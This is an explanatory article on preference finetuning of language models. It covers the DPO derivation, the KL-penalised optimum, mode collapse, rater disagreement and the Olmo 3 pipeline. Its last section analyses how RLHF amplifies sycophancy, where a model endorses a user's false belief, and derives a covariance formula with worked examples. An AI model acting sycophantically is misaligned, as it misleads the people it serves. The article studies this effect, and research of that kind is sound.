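# Preference finetuning of language models: how it changes behaviour and what causes its side effects

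## How preference finetuning works

Preference finetuning trains a language model on comparisons that mark one answer to a prompt as better than another. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then usually train it on examples of good answers, and then use comparisons. Preference finetuning makes the model more helpful and more likely to follow instructions. It also has side effects: answers to the same prompt become more alike, the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely, and small biases in the comparisons can become larger biases in the model's behaviour.

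Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate human text, including its errors. Comparisons between answers can then teach it to favour the ones people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it as true in half of its answers. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than example answers written by experts.

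### Answer probabilities and supervised finetuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest.

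The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π stands for the model. These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million. Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that answer is about −13.9.

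Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the network on prompts with example answers, raising the log-probability of each example answer token by token. The data doesn't mark any answer as bad, so other answers lose probability only because probabilities must sum to 1.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with a label that marks one answer as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). The label may come from a person or from another language model.

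To turn such labels into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing, since only gaps enter. The assumption is a strong one in another respect: it puts all answers on a single scale. If half the raters love terse answers and half hate them, the model can only record a gap near zero, the same as if nobody cared.

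A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, then train it to minimise −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the preference pairs.

### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores. Left alone this would go wrong, because a reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. So the objective includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT:

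maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The averages run over prompts and over the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those answers; it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means a smaller change. In addition to the reward model's reliability, Rafailov and colleagues cite variety as a reason for the penalty, which keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

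This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Substituting the formula for π_opt turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximises the objective.

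The training target is the distribution you get by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text because the sum runs over every string the model could write, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

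### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Take the logarithm of the optimum and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference r(A) − r(B). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains nothing but the two language models. Now put the model in training, π, where π_opt stood, and choose its weights to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For one pair, that means minimising

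loss = −log σ(β × m)

m = [log π(A | x) − log π_ref(A | x)] − [log π(B | x) − log π_ref(B | x)]

The margin m measures how much more training has shifted the model towards A than towards B. Training is then a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two answers the rater preferred.

The derivation relates the optima of the two procedures, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels correctly. It does not show how training proceeds for a real network with a finite set of pairs, or whether it reaches the optimum.

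### One pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer A a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer B a log-probability of −18. The reference model is then about seven times as likely to produce B as A. At the first training step, the model is identical to the reference, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, regardless of the two log-probabilities.

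In DPO, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities have opposite signs and the same weight, β × σ(−β × m), so each update pushes A up as strongly as it pushes B down. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these weights for a dozen preference losses. In this example, both weights are 0.05 at the start. The table shows the pair at some later states.

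| State of the model | log-prob. of A | log-prob. of B | Margin m | Loss | Push on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| A slightly up, B down | −19 | −25 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.031 |
| Both up | −11 | −17 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.031 |
| Both down | −24 | −30 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.031 |
| Moved the wrong way | −24 | −14 | −8 | 1.171 | 0.069 |

The push is largest when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The push never reaches zero, though. If the data always label this pair the same way, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it.

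Three rows in the table have identical losses because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the row where both fall, the chosen answer becomes about 55 times less likely, yet the loss drops by exactly as much as in the row where the chosen answer becomes more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, point out that nothing in a loss of this form prevents such a fall, which is common in practice. The loss for this pair also does not depend on which other answers gain the lost probability.

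The numbers 0.05 and 0.031 are weights on log-probabilities, not changes in them. Each weight multiplies the direction in which the network's parameters would move to make an answer more likely. These directions overlap when the two answers are similar, so an update can raise or lower the probability of both, even though their weights are equal in size and opposite in sign.

A common variant of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio, log π − log π_ref, by the number of tokens in the answer before taking the difference. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, compared several preference losses and found that only this length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same variant, with β = 5, to train OLMo 2, an open model family. Values of β from the two kinds of DPO cannot be compared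 directly, because length normalisation makes the effect of β depend on answer length. When both answers have 50 tokens, a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.1 in standard DPO; when both have 500, it is equivalent to 0.01.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Answers A and B can come from the model being trained, which makes the data on-policy, or from elsewhere, such as a public dataset or a different model, which makes the data off-policy. RLHF with PPO uses on-policy data because it samples new answers during training. The original DPO recipe starts with pairs written by the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse existing datasets. When the model that produced a dataset was unavailable, they first finetuned the reference model on the chosen answers to bring its output closer to the dataset's text.

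The distinction between on-policy and off-policy pairs is blurry. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. It describes a compromise in which the current model generates a batch of answers before training starts, and these are labelled once and mixed with older data. This avoids consulting a judge throughout training, but the batch becomes outdated as the model changes. Training on off-policy pairs may push the model strongly toward or away from texts it would almost never have written.

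### A current example: Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full pipeline in unusual detail. It describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the finished models, intermediate checkpoints and training data. Other researchers can therefore rerun single stages, as *WildTrace* (2026) did to study whether a model's training data can be detected. The two main lines are Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

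SFT teaches the model the response format and basic skills. The Think models train on about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces that other models wrote. Instruct starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and trains on roughly 2.2 million further examples without traces, including many that teach the model to call external tools.

The DPO stage is further from the textbook picture of human preferences. For the 200,000 Think pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers; the label rests on the assumption that the larger model's is better. The aim was to improve reasoning where imitation had stopped helping, and one experiment supports this idea rather well. A development model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average to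 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were worse than the model's earlier training data, so the model could learn only from the contrast with the rejected ones. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT-4.1 to improve general chat.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer, running code against tests, or checking that the text obeys explicit constraints. Training then favours answers that score above their group's average. The name does not fully fit Olmo 3, because open-ended chat prompts have no such check and a language model grades those answers from 0 to 1. The team also dropped the KL penalty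 at this stage, so the closed-form optimum above does not apply.

The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model give an impression of what each stage contributed:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, rated by a judge model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
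| PopQA (recall of facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought by far the largest gain in judged chat quality. The next stage reversed about a third of that gain, while performance in mathematics kept improving. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, find that Think loses most of its output diversity at SFT, and that DPO removes more diversity from Instruct than from Think.

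### Answer probability is not confidence

All these stages directly change answer probability, which is the probability that the model produces a particular text. This is different from the model's confidence that the text is correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might spread 95% of its probability evenly over ten ways of saying "Paris". Each phrasing then has a probability of only 9.5%, even though the model's confidence that the answer is Paris is about 95%. If training shifts nearly all of that probability to one phrasing, the probability of that phrasing rises about tenfold, but the model's confidence in the answer stays the same.

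Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or by counting how often repeated samples agree on the substance. In multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can also serve as a measure of confidence. Preference training can disturb this measure directly.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible answers. It is the average of −log π(y | x) over the model's own answers, and it is low when a few answers have most of the probability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are right. Neither entropy nor calibration determines the other, and low entropy does not necessarily mean lost ability. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, but on competition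 mathematics it was more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 32 attempts.

### Three places where a side effect can arise

The labels may favour the wrong quality, such as length. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so in Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was often the longer one, and in a fifth of cases it was longer by more than 564 tokens. A model that fits such pairs perfectly will be wordy, whichever algorithm trains it. The Olmo team addressed this in the data by limiting the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens.

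Even with perfect labels, the target distribution may be undesirable. The closed-form optimum keeps two answers with equal scores in the same proportion as in the reference model, and a small β turns modest differences in score into very large differences in probability. Better optimisation does not help, because it only brings the model closer to that target.

The remaining possible cause of side effects is the updates. Training takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of pairs, and every step on one pair also changes the model's answers to other prompts. The table row in which both answers became less likely shows an effect of this kind, since neither the labels nor the loss required it.

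In a real training run these causes are hard to tell apart. As the Olmo team increased the number of preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a logic benchmark levelled off or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The decline might come from the accumulated side effects of many updates. But longer training also fits the model more closely to the labels and may bring it nearer to its target, so a flaw in the labels or the target could cause the same decline.

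## What distribution the training aims for

The formula for the optimum shows how varied a model's answers would be if training succeeded completely. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the normalising term Z(x) cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities depends only on their reference probabilities, their rewards and β:

log [π_opt(A) / π_opt(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

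The optimum keeps the reference model's preference between the two answers and adds the reward difference, which a small β magnifies. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to argue that diversity collapse is often a property of the target distribution, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

### Equal rewards and equal reference probabilities

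Suppose answers A and B earn equal rewards, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. The optimum keeps their ratio at 3:1 for every value of β, so a developer can't make B catch up with A by lowering β. If the remaining 0.2 belongs to wrong answers with much lower rewards, the optimum nearly eliminates them and gives A almost 75% and B almost 25%. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer scores 1.

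If the two reference probabilities are equal and A's reward is higher by 0.1, then with β = 0.05 the ratio becomes e², or about 7.4:1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer A, yet A ends up with 88% of the pair's probability. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, their relative likelihood at the optimum depends on β. In one example, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a better but rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely if β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.5 the familiar answer is about four times as likely as the better one, and at β = 0.05 the better answer is about 22 times as likely.

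### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks describe minimising reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one peak of a distribution, and minimising forward KL as mass-covering, meaning it spreads over all peaks. Many researchers have therefore blamed reverse KL for the loss of variety.

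GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve for a target with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks whichever divergence it minimises, so whether it learns two peaks depends on whether the target has them.

Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one changes the target to

π_fwd(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

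where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward.) Two answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the 3:1 ratio in the first example survives here too. When β shrinks, Λ moves down towards the highest reward, and the best answers take nearly all of the probability.

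The forward penalty also concentrates the target on the higher-reward answer, but far less than reverse KL does when β is small. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the ratio of their target probabilities is 4.2:1 under the forward penalty and 7.4:1 under reverse KL. With β = 0.001, the ratios are about 200:1 and more than 10⁴³:1.

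Training with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL divergence between the model and its target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the forward penalty, despite its name, has no such equivalence with the forward KL divergence. Except in trivial cases, its gradient isn't the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

### Changing the rewards: MARA

If the target is the problem, one remedy is to choose a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. The developer first sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Within each batch of samples, the algorithm takes the good answer with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z, and gives every good answer y the new reward

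r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the example where the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. With β = 0.05, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.05 × log 3, or about 1.055. This increase exactly cancels A's 3:1 advantage in reference probability.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Many MARA runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

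This experiment supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. Both numbers have the same reward, so the target keeps them in the reference model's proportions. A complete collapse would match the target only if the reference model already produced one number almost exclusively. GX-Chen and colleagues also report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, and this implies that some settled on 2. No value of β makes 2 more likely than 1 at the optimum, so something in the updates must have caused those collapses.

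In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with a reward model, and then ten answers were sampled for each creative test prompt. The comparison methods were GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and RLOO, a closely related algorithm.

| Training | Reward from a separate reward model | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
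|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA has the highest rewards and slightly more distinct answers, but the standard errors on the answer counts are about 0.25, so most of the differences in those counts could be noise. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, did not recover at all. This may be because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts. Ten phrasings of the same idea count as ten good answers, so a uniform distribution over texts need not be uniform over ideas.

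The last test used models that write chemical formulas for drug candidates. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established method, on each of two tasks (6,834 compared with 6,569, and 5,635 compared with 5,433). MARA found fewer structurally dissimilar molecules on the first task (59 compared with 67) and about the same number on the second.

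### When raters disagree

The same equation shows what the optimum does to a disagreement between raters. If a fraction p of them prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap to log(p/(1 − p)). With a uniform reference model, the ratio at the optimum is then

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of raters prefer A to B and β is 0.1, the ratio of A to B is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58:1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this amplification of the majority preference and notes that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and the optimal model produces it 99.9999% of the time.

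Whether this is a flaw depends on why the raters disagree. If A is simply better and 40% of the labels are mistakes, amplification works like a majority vote and removes the noise. If the question is which policy would best reduce inequality, the 40% hold a real opinion that the model now almost never expresses. The labels alone don't show which case applies. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they use for their chat experiments, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

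For DPO, the 98% figure also depends on the loss averaging over many raters' labels for the pair. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit the pairs separately, the data don't show a 60–40 split and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the target is even more extreme than 98%.

A minority view can also be lost without amplification, because the reference model distorts the result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this with β set to 1, where the reward term reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model produces B 99 times as often as A, the optimum multiplies the two ratios, 1.5 and 1/99, and A gets only 1.5% of the pair's probability. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse. The distortion occurs even when the reward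 model has no errors. Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove it, because the reference probability still multiplies the result.

They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to check how lopsided reference models are. In many pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. That explanation would weaken the link between lopsided probabilities and lost opinions, because a long answer can be very improbable even when the view it expresses is common. A view's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that express it.

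### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the model's answers, which is high when the reference model would find those answers unlikely. A single β sets the price of both, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference. Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy its own weight, α:

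maximise: average of r(x, y) + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α). Setting α = β gives back the standard objective. A larger α weakens the effect of the rewards and flattens the reference model's probabilities. The table shows both effects for β = 0.1. The middle column assumes that 60% of raters prefer A and that the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The right-hand column assumes that the reference model makes a fluent answer a million times as likely as a garbled one, and that the reward model scores them equally.

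| α | Share of A | Fluent answer against garbled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 98% | 1,000,000:1 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1,000:1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16:1 |
| 1 | 60% | 4:1 |

At α = 1 the model matches the raters, but it also loses most of the reference model's protection against garbled text. Garbled texts vastly outnumber fluent ones, so making each one 1,000 times less likely than a fluent text may not be enough to keep them out of the model's output, unless the reward model also gives them low scores.

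The remedy that Xiao and colleagues derive corresponds to α = 1 with no cross-entropy term, and OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text when trained this way. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its tokens are, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They then applied the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This version produced natural text and reduced the mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

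These figures do not show that the answers became more varied. The Llama run with a mismatch of 1.57 had a reported entropy of 0.79, lower than the 1.05 after standard RLHF, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

Slocum and colleagues tested variety more directly. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with a DPO-style version of their own method, Soft Preference Learning, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Raising the sampling temperature after training also increases variety, by flattening the probabilities of each next token. Soft Preference Learning instead changes the temperature of whole answers, so at the optimum it preserves their order from most to least likely. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than token temperature for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat sampling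 methods that cut off unlikely tokens in six of the nine. Quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1.

In mathematics, variety helped only when the model was given many attempts at hard problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence on two multiple-choice benchmarks without lowering accuracy.

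### Why non-zero probability does not protect variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict all this. In its proof, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero, so every answer that the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

The mathematics is correct, but it rules out only the complete disappearance of an answer. In the example where 60% of raters prefer the majority answer, the minority answer keeps 1.7% of the probability, and a user who samples 16 answers has a 76% chance of never seeing it. With 80% of raters and the same β, it would appear about once in a million samples. Common sampling settings can make it even rarer by discarding unlikely tokens.

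Small probabilities also matter during training, because reinforcement learning only learns from answers that the model samples. If a correct answer doesn't appear in any batch, its reward can't directly raise its probability. Training may then fail to reach that answer even if the optimal distribution includes it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in which a valid way of solving a problem, once suppressed, becomes unreachable.

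### Other divergences and inverse-probability scaling

Several groups still report that a different divergence helps. Training with verifiable rewards often makes a model better at solving a problem on its first attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) attribute this to reverse KL. They report that replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or a related divergence improves both measures in mathematics and database queries. Their experiments cover Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

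This is compatible with the result that both penalties leave equally good answers in their original proportions. The method of Li et al. computes its penalty on answers sampled from the initial model. When a sample contains a rare solution, the penalty pushes the trained model towards it, even if that model has stopped producing it. A reverse KL penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so a solution that model has stopped producing hardly affects the penalty. The benefit may therefore come from the training updates, with little change in the target distribution. It isn't guaranteed, because ordinary forward KL penalties also failed in experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues.

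*Beyond Mode Collapse* also blames reverse KL. It constructs an explicit target distribution over a group of sampled answers and moves the model towards it by approximately minimising forward KL. The objection to forward penalties does not apply, because this method changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but reshapes the reference model to give more weight to rarer lines of reasoning where several look plausible.

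Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in reward maximisation itself. They analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable logit per answer and no KL penalty. There, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where p is the current probability and a is the advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the current average. Take A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, and let wrong answers with reward 0 have the remaining 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the rate is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so A pulls away from B although they are equally good. The drift slows down as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

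The standard objective includes a KL penalty, and its optimum keeps the ratio at 3:1, so the penalty must eventually stop the drift. Sinha and colleagues claim that the same equation holds with a KL penalty, but that can't be right for this objective. Their analysis fits training without a penalty, such as the last stage of Olmo 3.

Their correction, inverse-probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. The probability then no longer multiplies its own update, and training has a resting point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. The next table compares the ratio of A to B under each proposal, calculated from its formula. The forward KL entry in the right-hand column again assumes that no other answers exist.

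| Objective | Equal rewards, reference ratio 3:1 | Equal reference probabilities, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.05 | 3:1 | 7.4:1 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.05 | 3:1 | 4.2:1 |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.05, α = 0.1 | 1.7:1 | 2.7:1 |
| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Inverse-probability scaling, no KL penalty | 1:1 | 1.1:1 |

Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. Their version of GRPO recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers in three domains, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for ordinary GRPO. At least the first gain depends on tuning. The 44% was the best result from 15 settings, and with groups of four answers their version recovered 18%, barely above ordinary GRPO.

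Their molecule results are harder to interpret. On one of the tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues also used, the corrected method found 1,478 high-reward molecules and the REINVENT baseline found one. GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 5,433 with twice as many reward evaluations, which suggests that the two set-ups also differ in some other way.

Inverse-probability scaling is also a poor fit for preference data. Adding a constant to all Bradley-Terry scores leaves the preferences unchanged, but it would change a target proportional to reward. Under such a target, many weak answers can together take most of the probability from a good one. An answer with a reward of 1 would get only about 1% of the probability alongside a thousand answers with rewards of 0.1. The method also estimates an answer's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples, which works for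 a short list of possible results but not for open-ended chat, where two answers are almost never identical.

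## How biases in preference labels grow during training

People who compare two answers respond to more than quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, notes that a pleasing style can win a user's vote, the opening of an answer can count for too much, and a fast answer may seem more reliable than a slow one. Many of these effects are ordinary habits of judgement, so they are hard to prevent when collecting labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the biased preference more precise.

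Most of these biases are small, but training with a small β can turn them into large changes in behaviour. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

### The covariance formula

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly how much more often a trait appears at the optimum. Let g(y) measure the trait in answer y. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write E for an average over the reference model's answers to one prompt. The normalising term Z is then E[exp(r/β)], and the average of g at the optimum is

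E[g × exp(r/β)] / Z

Before training the average was E[g], which equals E[g] × Z / Z. Subtracting it gives

change in g = (E[g × exp(r/β)] − E[g] × E[exp(r/β)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The numerator is the covariance between the trait and the exponential of the reward. Z is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their exp(βr) is exp(r/β) here.)

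Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree with a user's false belief. The reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the user, and β is 0.5. The exponential weights are then e², or 7.39, for agreement and e, or 2.72, for correction. Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12, so the share of answers that agree rises to 0.3 × 7.39 / 4.12, or about 54%.

A reward gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. A gap of 0.1 means they prefer it in only 52.5%, but with β = 0.1 it produces the same rise to 54%. Few quality checks on a preference dataset would detect a bias this small.

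When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so only the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers matters. As β shrinks, the highest rewards dominate. For example, suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt agree with the user before training. Agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections score 0 90% of the time and 5 the other 10%. Corrections average only 0.5, so training with β = 5 raises the share of agreeing answers slightly, to 31%. With β = 1, the few corrections that score 5 dominate, and the share of agreeing answers falls to 7%. Changing only the strength of the KL penalty can therefore reverse the direction of a side effect.

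### When the reference model is already certain

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the trait. The product p × (1 − p) approaches zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. Training at the optimum only reweights answers that the reference model already produces, so it has little to work with if nearly all of them are alike. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user believes, is effectively immune.

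That holds only while the optimisation is weak. Z also depends on p, and a rare trait with a large enough reward advantage can still become dominant. In the table, the reward gap is fixed at 0.5 and the starting frequency varies.

| Agreement before training | At the optimum, β = 0.5 | At the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

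A model that agrees with a false belief in one of every hundred answers before preference finetuning would still rarely do so after training with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it would agree most of the time if training reaches the optimum.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

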